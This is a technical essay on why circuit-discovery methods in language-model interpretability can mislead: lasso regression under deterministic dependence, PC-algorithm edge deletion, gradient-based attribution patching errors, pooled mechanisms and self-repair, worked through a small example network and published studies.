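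Real prompts have the same problem. When Wang and colleagues replaced the names in their sentences with three unrelated ones, they changed who was mentioned and also removed the repetition of "John", so a patch from such a sentence carries both changes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises a similar concern about comparing step-by-step answers with direct ones. They also differ in how often they contain words such as "Wait" and "But", so a feature that separates them may be responding to those words rather than to the reasoning.

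The remedy is to use prompts that differ in one respect at a time. A second set of altered sentences, with new names but the same pattern of repetition, would separate the two changes in Wang and colleagues' case. This isn't always possible. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them. Patching a single SAE feature instead of a whole activation narrows the difference to one direction, but if that feature blends A and B, the patch still changes both.

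## Exact dependence and near-duplicate units

A better set of prompts might separate sentiment from topic, but some units move together on every possible input because the network computes one from the other. The small network contains such a pair. Y has two causes, B and C, and an analyst who records both has left out nothing that matters for its equation. But C = 2B on every input, so a fitted equation for Y reduces to

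$$Y = bB + cC = (b + 2c)B.$$

Since Y always equals 5B, any weights with b + 2c = 5 predict it perfectly. The true weights, −1 and 3, do this, but so do 5 and 0, or 105 and −50. Recording more inputs can't help, because they all satisfy the same equation. The recordings determine B's total effect on Y, which is b + 2c, but not how this effect divides between the bypass and the path through C.

The lasso still returns an answer. If the analyst doesn't standardise the predictors, it puts all the weight on C, because C is twice as large as B and so needs half the weight for the same fit. With a very small penalty, it gives B a weight of 0 and C a weight of 2.5, which deletes a real edge and understates the other one.

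Standardising turns B and C into identical predictors, so the lasso objective is the same for all weights on the line segment from (5, 0) to (0, 2.5). The true weights have opposite signs, which puts them outside this range and makes their penalty 40% higher. The algorithm determines which of the tied weights are returned. FISTA, which CircuitLasso uses, updates all the weights together, so if they start at zero, it splits the effect evenly and returns about 2.5 and 1.25.

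An intervention gives the correct direct effects. The input U1 = 1, U2 = 2 gives B = 2, C = 4 and Y = 10. Setting C to 5 while keeping B at 2 gives Y = 13, so C's direct effect on Y is 3, and B's must be 5 − 2 × 3 = −1.

Premise 4 of the causal reading, that the causes vary separately in the data, fails here. The general form of this premise is called positivity. It requires every value of X that we want to compare to have some chance of occurring, whatever values the other causes take. But B = 2 and C = 5 cannot occur together in an ordinary run.

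Assuming the right functional form can sometimes make up for this. If C were max(0, B), B would still determine C, but the two would not be proportional, so a linear regression would find the coefficients −1 and 3. This would work only because the analyst had assumed that Y is linear in B and C, since a piecewise linear function of B alone would fit just as well.

The choice of variables can also create exact linear dependence in a transformer. The residual stream after an attention step is the stream before it plus the attention output, so a regression with all three as predictors can't determine a separate weight for each.

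### What noise does for other regressions

In most sciences, noise provides the separate variation. Suppose C were 2B + N, where N is random and independent of everything else. C would then vary among cases with the same B, much as it would in a small experiment on C, and a regression on passive recordings would find the coefficients −1 and 3.

Units in a network have no such noise. The remainder in a fitted equation is approximation error, which depends on the same inputs as the predictors. For example, if the network computed C = B² and B's distribution were symmetric around zero, the best straight line would be flat and the remainder would be B² minus its average. B would determine this remainder exactly, so C would have no variation independent of B.

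Yin and colleagues list what the theorems about learning linear SEMs would require, including noise that is either non-Gaussian or Gaussian with equal variances. They rightly decline to rely on these theorems or to assume that the remainder is independent of the parents. Such theorems use the noise mainly to work out which way the edges point. The order of computation already settles that, so losing this use of the noise matters much less than losing the separate variation.

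Approximation error does the most damage when two units are nearly proportional. Let C = 2B + d, where d is a small deviation with standard deviation 0.1, and let the true equation for Y contain a small nonlinear term e, also with standard deviation 0.1, that the regression ignores. If neither d nor e is correlated with B, the fitted weight of C is

$$3 + \frac{\text{Cov}(e,d)}{\text{Var}(d)}.$$

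If the correlation between e and d is 0.5, C's weight becomes 3.5 and B's becomes −2, twice its true size. The fit would still look almost perfect, because e accounts for only 0.03% of the variance of Y.

### How the PC algorithm deletes true edges

Some methods search for a causal graph by testing for independence instead of fitting weights. They rely on d-separation, a rule for reading independences off a graph. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it as a chain (X → Y → Z) or as a common cause (X ← Y → Z). If two arrows on the path point into a variable (X → Y ← Z), that variable blocks the path unless we hold it, or something it affects, fixed.

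If the graph is right, d-separated variables are independent. Distributional faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), the classic violation is two paths whose effects cancel. For example, if the bypass in the small network had a weight of −6, B would have two edges leading towards Y but no total effect on it. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) also lists deterministic relations among the violations.

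The PC algorithm needs faithfulness. As *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) describes it, the algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge if the two are independent given some set of the others. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, work through the chain X → Y → Z when Y is a function of X:

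1. Given Y, X provides no further information about Z, so the algorithm removes the edge between X and Z. This is correct.
2. Given X, Y is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. The algorithm therefore removes the edge between Y and Z, which is real.

Z ends up with no edges, even though changing Y would change Z. In a network, Z would also be a function of Y, which makes the problem worse. In the small network, B, C and Y each determine the other two, so this rule removes all three true edges. Faster versions of the algorithm condition only on variables that are still neighbours, so they don't remove every edge, but which edges remain depends on the order of the tests.

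*How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) shows that a PC graph can be wrong even if it contains no conflicts or ambiguities to indicate an error. In one of its examples, the algorithm usually missed a total effect of 0.04 even with 10,000 samples.

Yin and colleagues compare the PC algorithm to methods that find circuits by removing one edge at a time. But those methods test edges by intervention, so they don't wrongly classify a determined unit as irrelevant the way step 2 does.

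### Is there a better kind of graph?

Deterministic dependence does not always rule out a faithful graph. Let D = U2 and S = A + D. A and D determine S completely, but the graph A → S ← D is faithful because the only independence is between A and D. The post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* is therefore slightly too strong when it states that no faithful graph exists over a network's activations because every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below.

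The problem appears with one more layer. If V = 2S, then V is independent of S given A and D, and independent of A and D given S. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that no causal graph can represent both facts unless V is unrelated to all the other variables. So the post is right about any network where an analyst records three or more complete layers.

That rules out inferring the graph from independences. It matters less for edge scores, because the network's wiring is already known and neither regression nor intervention requires faithfulness.

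The post recommends factored space models, which Garrabrant and colleagues propose as an alternative to causal graphs. These models describe variables in terms of independent sources of variation. A variable's history is the smallest set of sources that determines it. In the small network, A has the history {U1}, D has {U2}, and B, C and Y all have {U1, U2}. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap, and a more elaborate definition covers independence given a third variable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that structural independence holds exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every probability distribution in which the sources are independent of each other.

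This repairs the theory of independence for variables that determine each other and for summaries included alongside the units they summarise. One of the paper's examples is an average together with the numbers it was computed from. No faithful graph can include them all if the average also affects something else.

It doesn't recover the split between −1 and 3 or provide any edge scores. Garrabrant and colleagues define one variable as strictly before another if its history is a proper part of the other's. B, C and Y have the same history, so this definition can't even establish which of them comes first. It does place A before B, although both are in the first layer and neither affects the other.

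The theorem is also hard to apply in practice because it covers only variables with finitely many possible values and requires the analyst to first find the independent sources behind the inputs. Nobody has a list of these sources for English sentences. The analyst can always treat the whole sentence as a single source, but then every unit that varies has the same history. Garrabrant and colleagues mention interpretability as an application that interests them but don't develop it.

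### Near-duplicates and the lasso

Units that are strongly correlated without being exact copies cause a different problem. Least squares can separate them if there are enough data, but the lasso's penalty can still select the wrong ones. GPT-2 small probably has many such units, because its features overlap across layers. Yin and colleagues found features related to "-self" in each of layers 8 to 12, and a feature in layer 9 that merges concepts from two features in layer 8.

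Suppose M = P + Q, where P and Q are independent, and a third unit K has no effect on M but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. All three predictors have variance 1. If the lasso kept only the two true edges, it would shrink both weights by λ/2 and leave a remainder of (λ/2)(P + Q). Giving K some weight would then reduce the squared error at a rate of

$$2 \cdot \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(0.6 + 0.6) = 1.2\lambda,$$

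while the penalty would rise at a rate of only λ. So at any λ above 0, the two true edges alone can't be the solution. The table shows the exact solutions.

| λ | Weight of P | Weight of Q | Weight of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false edge is already the strongest at λ = 1, and it is the only edge left at λ = 2. Any penalty that removes it also removes every other edge.

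The general rule comes from Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. Take a unit that has no effect on the receiver, and predict it from the true causes by least squares, with coefficients $g_k$. If the true causes have weights $\beta_k$ in the receiver's equation, the irrepresentable condition requires

$$\Big|\sum_k g_k \,\text{sign}(\beta_k)\Big| < 1$$

for every such unit. Zhao and Yu prove that, apart from a technicality about sums that approach 1, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right edges as the data grow. If an irrelevant unit violates it, no amount of data and no choice of penalty will help.

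K violates the condition because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above 1. If M were P − Q, the sum would be 0 and the lasso would leave K out. The condition also explains two earlier results. The lasso correctly left A out of the equation for C because A's coefficient in a regression on B is 0.8, which is below 1. It replaced ten weak causes with the false edge from A to R because the ten coefficients, after standardising, add up to 1.29.

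Zhao and Yu assume independent noise, which a network doesn't have. The failure can still occur in a network, since the example with K contains no noise. Their guarantee of success may not hold there, because approximation error can be correlated with the predictors.

### More features than recorded inputs

Both problems get worse in a large dictionary of features. The regressions of Yin and colleagues have 32,768 candidate parents but only 8,551 sentences, so there are at least 24,217 independent ways to change a receiver's weights without changing its predicted value on any sentence. In the small network, the only way is to raise b by 2 for every 1 taken off c.

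Zhao and Yu show that the lasso can find the right edges even when there are more features than inputs, if there are few true causes, their weights aren't too small and the irrepresentable condition holds. But the condition has to hold for every irrelevant feature, and more true causes make it harder to satisfy. If a receiver has ten independent causes with positive weights, an irrelevant feature needs a correlation of only slightly more than 0.1 with each of them to get a false edge. Correlations of this size are probably common among features averaged over a sentence, if only because sentence length affects all the averages. An analyst can't check the condition directly, because that requires knowing the true causes.

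The adaptive lasso would remove the false edge from K, because an initial least-squares fit gives K a weight of 0. But when there are more features than sentences, least squares has no unique solution to start from.

### Separating duplicates, or leaving them together

Knowing the order of computation rules out an edge from C to B but doesn't determine how B's effect on Y is divided between the direct edge and the path through C. Knowing the wiring in more detail can help. If no connection bypassed C, B could affect Y only through C, and b would have to be 0. But a transformer's residual stream allows almost every bypass, so this constraint rarely applies.

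Random interventions are the most direct remedy. For least squares, a single run with C changed and B held fixed is enough to give the small network's coefficients, −1 for B and 3 for C. The lasso needs far more, because its penalty can outweigh a small amount of evidence. Suppose the analyst adds an independent random number to C in every run and uses an unscaled lasso with λ = 0.5. If the random number has a variance of 5, equal to C's own, the lasso returns −0.5 for B and 2.85 for C. If its variance is 1, the edge from B disappears again. It would be better to use the lasso only to narrow down the candidates, then fit those that remain by least squares on runs that include interventions.

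The interventions also have to change the duplicate units separately. In a toy experiment, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* swapped the activations of whole subcircuits between inputs. This singled out one set of units as the best explanation, but every tested choice of edges among those units scored the same. The post suggests that there may be a limit to what activation-based methods can distinguish. The small network illustrates a simpler possible reason for the equal scores. Replacing both B and C with their values from another input preserves C = 2B, so every split with b + 2c = 5 predicts the same output. Changing C alone would tell the splits apart.

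Another option is to treat duplicates as one variable. In an example from *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), a deterministic relation inside a group of variables makes the PC algorithm miss the group's link to an outside variable, but treating the group as a single vector recovers it. Grouping B with C would correctly show that the pair affects Y by 5 per unit of B, without determining how that effect divides between B and C. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes an older approach, which removes every variable that others determine. Applied strictly, this would remove everything in a network except its input, so the analyst still has to decide which units count as duplicates.

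Analysts can also report all the answers that fit equally well. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) do this for systems that learn to drive by copying people. A system that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the brake light is on, which matches the recorded driving but fails on the road. De Haan et al. therefore train a policy for many possible sets of causes, find the situations where the policies disagree most, and ask an expert what to do there. The same strategy works in the small network. The weights (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (−1, 3) give the same Y on every ordinary input, but they predict that raising C by 1 on its own will change Y by 0, 2.5 and 3. An analyst who has all three answers can choose between them by raising C on its own in a single run.

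## Nonlinear units: when slope, gradient and replacement disagree

One run is enough to choose between these answers because the small network is linear. Raising C by 1 raises Y by 3, regardless of the input or C's starting value. Few units in a real network behave this way, and for the others "the effect of x on y" can mean at least three different numbers.

Let x be the sender of an edge and y = f(x, z) the receiver, where z stands for the receiver's other inputs.

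- The regression slope belongs to a set of inputs. If x is the only predictor, it is Cov(x, y)/Var(x).
- The gradient belongs to one input. It is ∂f/∂x, the rate at which y responds to a tiny change in x.
- The replacement effect belongs to one input and one new value. It is f(x′, z) − f(x, z), and dividing it by x′ − x makes it comparable with the other two.

For the edge from B to C, where C = 2B, the slope, gradient and replacement scores are all 2 on every input. They also agree for any other linear equation, provided the regression includes the required causes.

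### A rectifier

The rectifier, y = max(0, x), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If x is normally distributed over the prompts with variance 1, the slope of y on x depends on the mean of x.

| Mean of x | Regression slope |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 |

The network is the same in all three rows, but an analyst using the first set of prompts would conclude that the edge hardly exists, while one using the third would give it nearly full strength.

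The reason is that the slope is a weighted average of gradients:

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(x, f(x))}{\text{Var}(x)} = \int f'(t)\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad w(t) = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, \mathbf{1}[x>t])}{\text{Var}(x)},$$

where **1**[x > t] is 1 if x exceeds t and 0 otherwise. When x is normal, w is simply the density of x, so the slope is the average gradient. For the rectifier, that is the share of prompts on which x is positive. When x takes only two values, like a feature that is either off or at one fixed level, w is spread evenly between them, and the slope equals the replacement effect per unit. So a regression coefficient can resemble either of the other numbers, depending on how the activations are distributed.

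A straight line can fit the data well and still mispredict the effect of changing x. When x has a mean of 2, the line explains more than 99% of the variance of y, but it predicts that lowering x from 0 to −2 would lower y by almost 2, whereas y would stay at 0.

The gradient and the replacement effect can disagree on a single input. At x = −1 the gradient is 0, which predicts no change, but replacing x with 1 raises y by 1, or 0.5 per unit of x. At x = 1 the gradient is 1, which predicts that y will fall by 2 if x drops to −1, twice the actual fall of 1.

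### A product

Now let y = PQ, where P and Q are independent and have mean 0. Both slopes are zero, because

$$\text{Cov}(P, PQ) = E[P^2]\,E[Q] = 0.$$

Yet both units affect y. When Q is 3, raising P by 1 raises y by 3, and when Q is −3, the same change lowers y by 3. These effects cancel over the prompts, so zero is the correct average effect, but it doesn't mean the edge is missing.

Averaging gradients or replacement effects also gives zero, as in Wu and Barez's signed score, unless one takes absolute values before averaging, as Syed and colleagues do.

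Transformers multiply activations in every layer. An attention head's output at position i is

$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the information the head takes from position j. The weight $a_{ij}$ depends in turn on the product of a query computed at i and a key computed at j. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that many modern models also use gated neuron blocks, such as SwiGLU, in which one function of the residual stream multiplies another.

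### Does a real dependence give a nonzero coefficient?

CircuitLasso fits linear equations to these layers. Yin and colleagues defend this by claiming that where a real dependence exists, the regression coefficient is "generically nonzero", meaning nonzero except by coincidence. They offer no proof, but the product is a fair test. If P and Q are independent with means $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$, then

$$PQ = \mu_Q P + \mu_P Q - \mu_P\mu_Q + (P-\mu_P)(Q-\mu_Q).$$

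The last term is uncorrelated with both P and Q, so the slope for P is the mean of Q, and the slope for Q is the mean of P. Both slopes are nonzero unless one of the means is exactly zero, so the claim holds in the literal sense.

It is less reassuring in practice, because people who build datasets create such coincidences on purpose. Suppose one unit is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, a second does the same for the verb, and a third multiplies the two, giving 1 when noun and verb agree and −1 when they don't. If the dataset contains equal numbers of all four combinations, as a careful designer would ensure, the third unit's slopes on the other two are both exactly zero.

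The lasso penalty can also remove an edge whose effect on y is large. If P and Q have variance 1 and Q has a mean of 0.1, the slope for P is 0.1. A lasso with λ = 0.5 removes any edge with a slope below 0.25, including this one, although changing P by 1 typically moves y up or down by about 0.8. Slopes can be even smaller for sparse features. If P and Q are each 1 on a random 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, each gets a slope of 0.01, even though switching P on while Q is active raises y from 0 to 1. Features that tend to be active together would get larger slopes.

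A nonlinear regression can represent a product. Yin and colleagues say their nonlinear version finds essentially the same skeleton as the linear one, and this holds for most of the InterpBench circuits. But in the two circuits where the linear version found no edges, the nonlinear one halved the number of errors. Adding products as extra predictors instead would take a lot of computation, since 32,768 features form about 537 million pairs.

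### Edge attribution patching

The effects so far were effects on the receiver. For an edge's output effect, f includes everything after the edge, so there are many more places for nonlinearity to enter. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method of Syed and colleagues, avoids a separate run for every edge by estimating this effect from a gradient:

$$\text{EAP} = (e' - e)\cdot\nabla_e L(z).$$

Here e and e′ are the edge's values on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is the measure of the output, and z is the clean prompt as a list of token embeddings. The formula assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate until the replacement is complete.

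Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, because the residual stream is a sum. Each edge's value is one term in the receiver's input, so all edges into the same receiver have the same gradient and differ only in e′ − e.

If the gradient is zero, so is the score. Syed and colleagues point out that this always happens when L is the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the model's normal ones. The divergence is at its minimum before anything changes, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that, more generally, a near-zero gradient at the clean activation makes the score small however much the activation matters. The rectifier at x = −1 is the extreme case, since its gradient there is exactly zero.

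Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m points on the straight line between the embeddings of the corrupted prompt, z′, and those of the clean one:

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (e' - e)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_e L\Big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big).$$

With m = 1 this is EAP, as Wu and Barez note. The table compares both methods with actual replacement when the output is the unit itself. It assumes many steps for EAP-IG and activations that change steadily along the line. For the product, the clean values are P = 2 and Q = 3, and both corrupted values are 1.

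| Replacement | True effect | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier, x from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rectifier, x from 1 to −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Product, P from 2 to 1 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Product, Q from 3 to 1 | −4 | −4 | −3 |

EAP-IG corrects both errors on the rectifier but introduces two on the product, where EAP is exact. This happens because EAP-IG moves the whole prompt. As P changes from 2 to 1, Q also changes from 3 to 1, so the average gradient for P is 2 instead of 3. The two EAP-IG scores add up to −5, the change in y when both units change together, while the effects of patching P and Q separately add up to −7. So EAP-IG is closer to dividing up a joint change than to estimating the effect of patching one edge.

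### How accurate are the gradient scores?

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, and found a weak relation (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which mostly reflects the weak correlation. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the slope would be 0.52 even if the two sets of scores had equal spread. The slope therefore doesn't show that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are, as Syed and colleagues inferred. They have better evidence from a few outlying edges, where they moved the edge's value gradually from clean to corrupted. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so EAP did overestimate those effects.

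Despite the weak match, EAP recovered published circuits better on two of three tasks than ACDC, which patches edges one at a time. A score can therefore estimate an effect poorly and still separate important edges from unimportant ones.

EAP-IG usually finds better circuits than EAP, but its advantage varies by task. Hanna and colleagues report that it does much better on subject-verb agreement and hypernymy (knowing that a dog is an animal, for instance). On GPT-2's name-completion task, both methods reached a circuit faithfulness of only about 0.6, while circuits from activation patching soon exceeded 0.8. Activation patching had no clear advantage on comparing numbers or recalling capitals. Testing a circuit means corrupting all edges outside it at once, so a score that divides a joint change among edges may suit that test better than one that measures each edge's effect alone.

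Comparisons from 2026 mostly score whole attention heads or other components instead of edges. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of the gradient estimate with a Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in the component's activation, then

$$\text{true effect} = \nabla L\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where the matrix H describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. The first term is the gradient estimate. Computing the second takes one more backward pass. Much of the curvature comes from the network after the component, which is why a correction based on a neuron's own activation function made matters worse, with errors above 750%.

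The next table gives some of their results. Each error is averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. Unlike in EAP-IG, integrated gradients here follow the replacement of one head at a time. The last column shows the second-order correction applied in five steps.

| Model and task | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Second-order |
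|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |

The corrections work well for names and poorly for facts. The poor results are odd because adding up the gradient along the path from the old activation to the new one must approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller. On facts, two ways of doing this ended with nearly the same large error. That suggests they had converged on something other than the measured effect, perhaps because the gradients and the patching effects were not computed for quite the same replacement. Curvature is unlikely to explain the remaining error.

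Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, half the size of the curvature term divided by the gradient estimate, to flag components that need correction. On Pythia-410M, at their suggested threshold, the score flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The score fails for a rectifier whose input goes from 1 to −1. The curvature at the starting point is zero, so the score is zero, indicating perfect reliability, even though the estimate is twice the true effect. Their theory excludes this case by assuming smooth functions, but a smooth function that bends sharply some distance from the starting point causes the same problem.

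Two other results show how hard it is to predict where gradients will work. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the suspicion that normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer, causes most of the error in gradient estimates. Removing it from GPT-2 small left the estimates about as inaccurate as before. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), gradient scores correlated strongly with patching in one robot-control model (r = 0.95) but had no detectable correlation with it in another (r = 0.09).

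Averaging over prompts doesn't reliably remove these errors, because they tend to go in the same direction. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80% of the error and each component's error recurred from prompt to prompt. Because the errors recur, they can be corrected. Measuring some effects exactly on a few prompts, and adding each component's typical error to its average score, cut the error of average effects on a fact-recall task by 75% to 79%. An analyst who can do some patching could apply the same correction to edges.

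### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) handles nonlinearity by building a replacement for the network that holds the nonlinear steps between features fixed for one prompt, rather than approximating the network around one input. The result is an attribution graph.

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose sparse features stand in for the network's neuron blocks. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer's block and later ones. For a given prompt, the method then freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run. It also adds an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a block's output. With all this fixed, information travels between features only through additions and multiplications by constants, so the input to feature t is an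 exact sum,

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t} + \text{constant},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and w is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t. The edge score is the contribution $a_s w_{s\to t}$. Token embeddings and error terms contribute in the same way.

The contributions sum exactly to the feature's input, but the feature's activation still depends on a threshold. With a rectifier, contributions of 3, 2 and −4 give an input of 1 and an activation of 1. Removing the contribution of 2 would make the input −1 and the activation 0, so the activation would fall by 1 instead of 2. Each score is also a contribution rather than an effect per unit of activation, so an inactive feature has a score of 0 on every outgoing edge, even if switching it on would change the answer.

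Freezing attention leaves out why a head attends where it does. If y = PQ, where P is an attention weight of 0.5 and Q = 8, the graph assigns the whole contribution of 4 to Q's edge and has no edge for whatever set P to 0.5. In Wang and colleagues' name-completion task, such a graph could show that certain heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but it would omit the arguably more interesting influence of the four earlier heads that make them attend to "Mary" and not "John".

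Freezing normalisation hides competition between units. Suppose the residual stream is the pair (3, 4) and the next layer receives it divided by its length, 5, as (0.6, 0.8). If the first number rises to 6 and the length stays frozen at 5, the layer receives (1.2, 0.8). Without freezing, the length becomes 7.2 and the layer receives (0.83, 0.55). The first input rises by much less than the frozen calculation predicts, and the second falls even though its value in the residual stream is still 4.

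Wu and Barez also object that transcoders and similar surrogates often fail to reconstruct the activations they replace, and so may not capture how the model computes. The error terms keep the sum exact, but a large error term is an edge with no explanation. Within these limits, an attribution graph avoids the problem that the rectifier caused for regression. It describes one prompt, so its scores don't depend on which other prompts the analyst included.

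### One coefficient for several mechanisms

A regression fits the same coefficients to all its prompts. Suppose y = gx, where the gate g is 1 on arithmetic problems and 0 on film reviews, so the slope is 1 on the problems and 0 on the reviews. If x has mean 0 on both kinds of text, the slope in the pooled dataset is the share of x's total variation that comes from the problems. With equal numbers of each, the pooled slope is 0.5 if x varies equally on both and 0.2 if its variance is four times as large on the reviews, and neither value describes the edge on any prompt.

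If the averages of x and y both differ between the two kinds of text, the slope can be nonzero even when x never affects y. This is confounding, with the kind of text as the common cause.

Such mixtures are hard to notice from a circuit's performance, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Rai, Geva and Yao. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition and for entity binding, keeping the top 5% of edges in each circuit. In the entity-binding task, a text lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the contents of one box. They then repeated the search on an even mixture of the two tasks. Faithfulness is 1 if a circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every edge corrupted.

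| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, but it is mostly two circuits combined. Of its edges, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. Someone who looked only at its faithfulness could mistake it for a single mechanism.

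Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither direction in 7. In one model, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 on the variant that asked for the eighth object.

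A failure to transfer is limited evidence that two variants use different mechanisms. The typical overlap implies that circuits shared about 62% of their edges in pairs where neither transferred, compared with about 70% where both did. Two variants could use the same edges at somewhat different strengths, so that a fixed cutoff keeps an essential edge for one and drops it for the other. But a difference in strength is enough to make a pooled regression coefficient misleading.

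Their remedy is to group the prompts before looking for circuits. They compute EAP-IG scores for each prompt, mark the edges that together hold 99% of the total score, compress each prompt's list of marked edges to 20 numbers, and cluster the prompts. On mixtures of tasks, each cluster contained only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, although the researchers had set the number of clusters equal to the number of variants. In 4 of the 7, different clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups.

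Yin and colleagues acknowledge that CircuitLasso returns one circuit for a population of prompts. To explain a single decision, they multiply each feature's coefficient in the equation for the final verdict by the feature's activation on that prompt. This is reasonable because that equation is a weighted sum of features. The same step wouldn't correct an edge score between units, because the coefficient itself can be wrong for the prompt. In the rectifier example with a mean of 0, a prompt with x = −1 would get an edge score of 0.5, although x contributes nothing to y there. The ungrammatical sentences in their data come from linguistics publications and probably break many different grammar rules, so the prompts may well involve a mix of mechanisms.

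Wu and Barez found that circuits of 1,000 edges, each built by scoring a single name-completion prompt, recovered less than half of GPT-2's performance on those prompts, while one built from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance overall. They attribute the weaker recovery to noisy gradients, which averaging smooths out, and to interactions that single-edge scores ignore. So averaging helps when the prompts share a mechanism. One could fit a regression to each cluster separately and check whether the coefficients agree, but with ten equal clusters, each fit would have only about 855 sentences for selecting among 32,768 possible parents.

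## Limits of intervention: redundancy, compensation and abnormal states

Intervening on a unit answers the objection from confounding, because it cuts the unit off from its own causes. But the size of the resulting change can still mislead. Suppose the output is

$$Y = P + \max(0,\, 1 - P),$$

with P between 0 and 1, and treat the second term as a unit S. On an input where P is 1, S is 0 and Y is 1. Setting P to 0 raises S to 1, so Y stays at 1, and an analyst who tests units by removing them would conclude that P doesn't matter. But if S stays at 0 while P drops to 0, Y drops to 0 too. So P has a direct effect of 1 on Y and a total effect of 0. A regression does no better than the removal, because Y is 1 on every input and the lasso would delete both edges.

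### Self-repair in language models

McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its values on other prompts and let the later layers respond.

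For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone should have done, even though removal could also disrupt later layers. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some later blocks of neurons that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units, caused such backups, but this model was trained without it.

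Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used general text instead of factual prompts. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Part of it came from normalisation. Let n be the number by which the model divides the final residual stream, n′ its value after the removal, L the original logit and D the change in the head's direct effect. The logit then changes by

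$$\Delta L = \Big(\frac{n}{n'} - 1\Big)L + \frac{n}{n'}\,D$$

if nothing else responds. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, which makes n/n′ greater than 1 and amplifies everything that remains. For example, if L is 10, D is −0.5 and n/n′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no later head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalisation at around 30%, which they regard as a rough indication.

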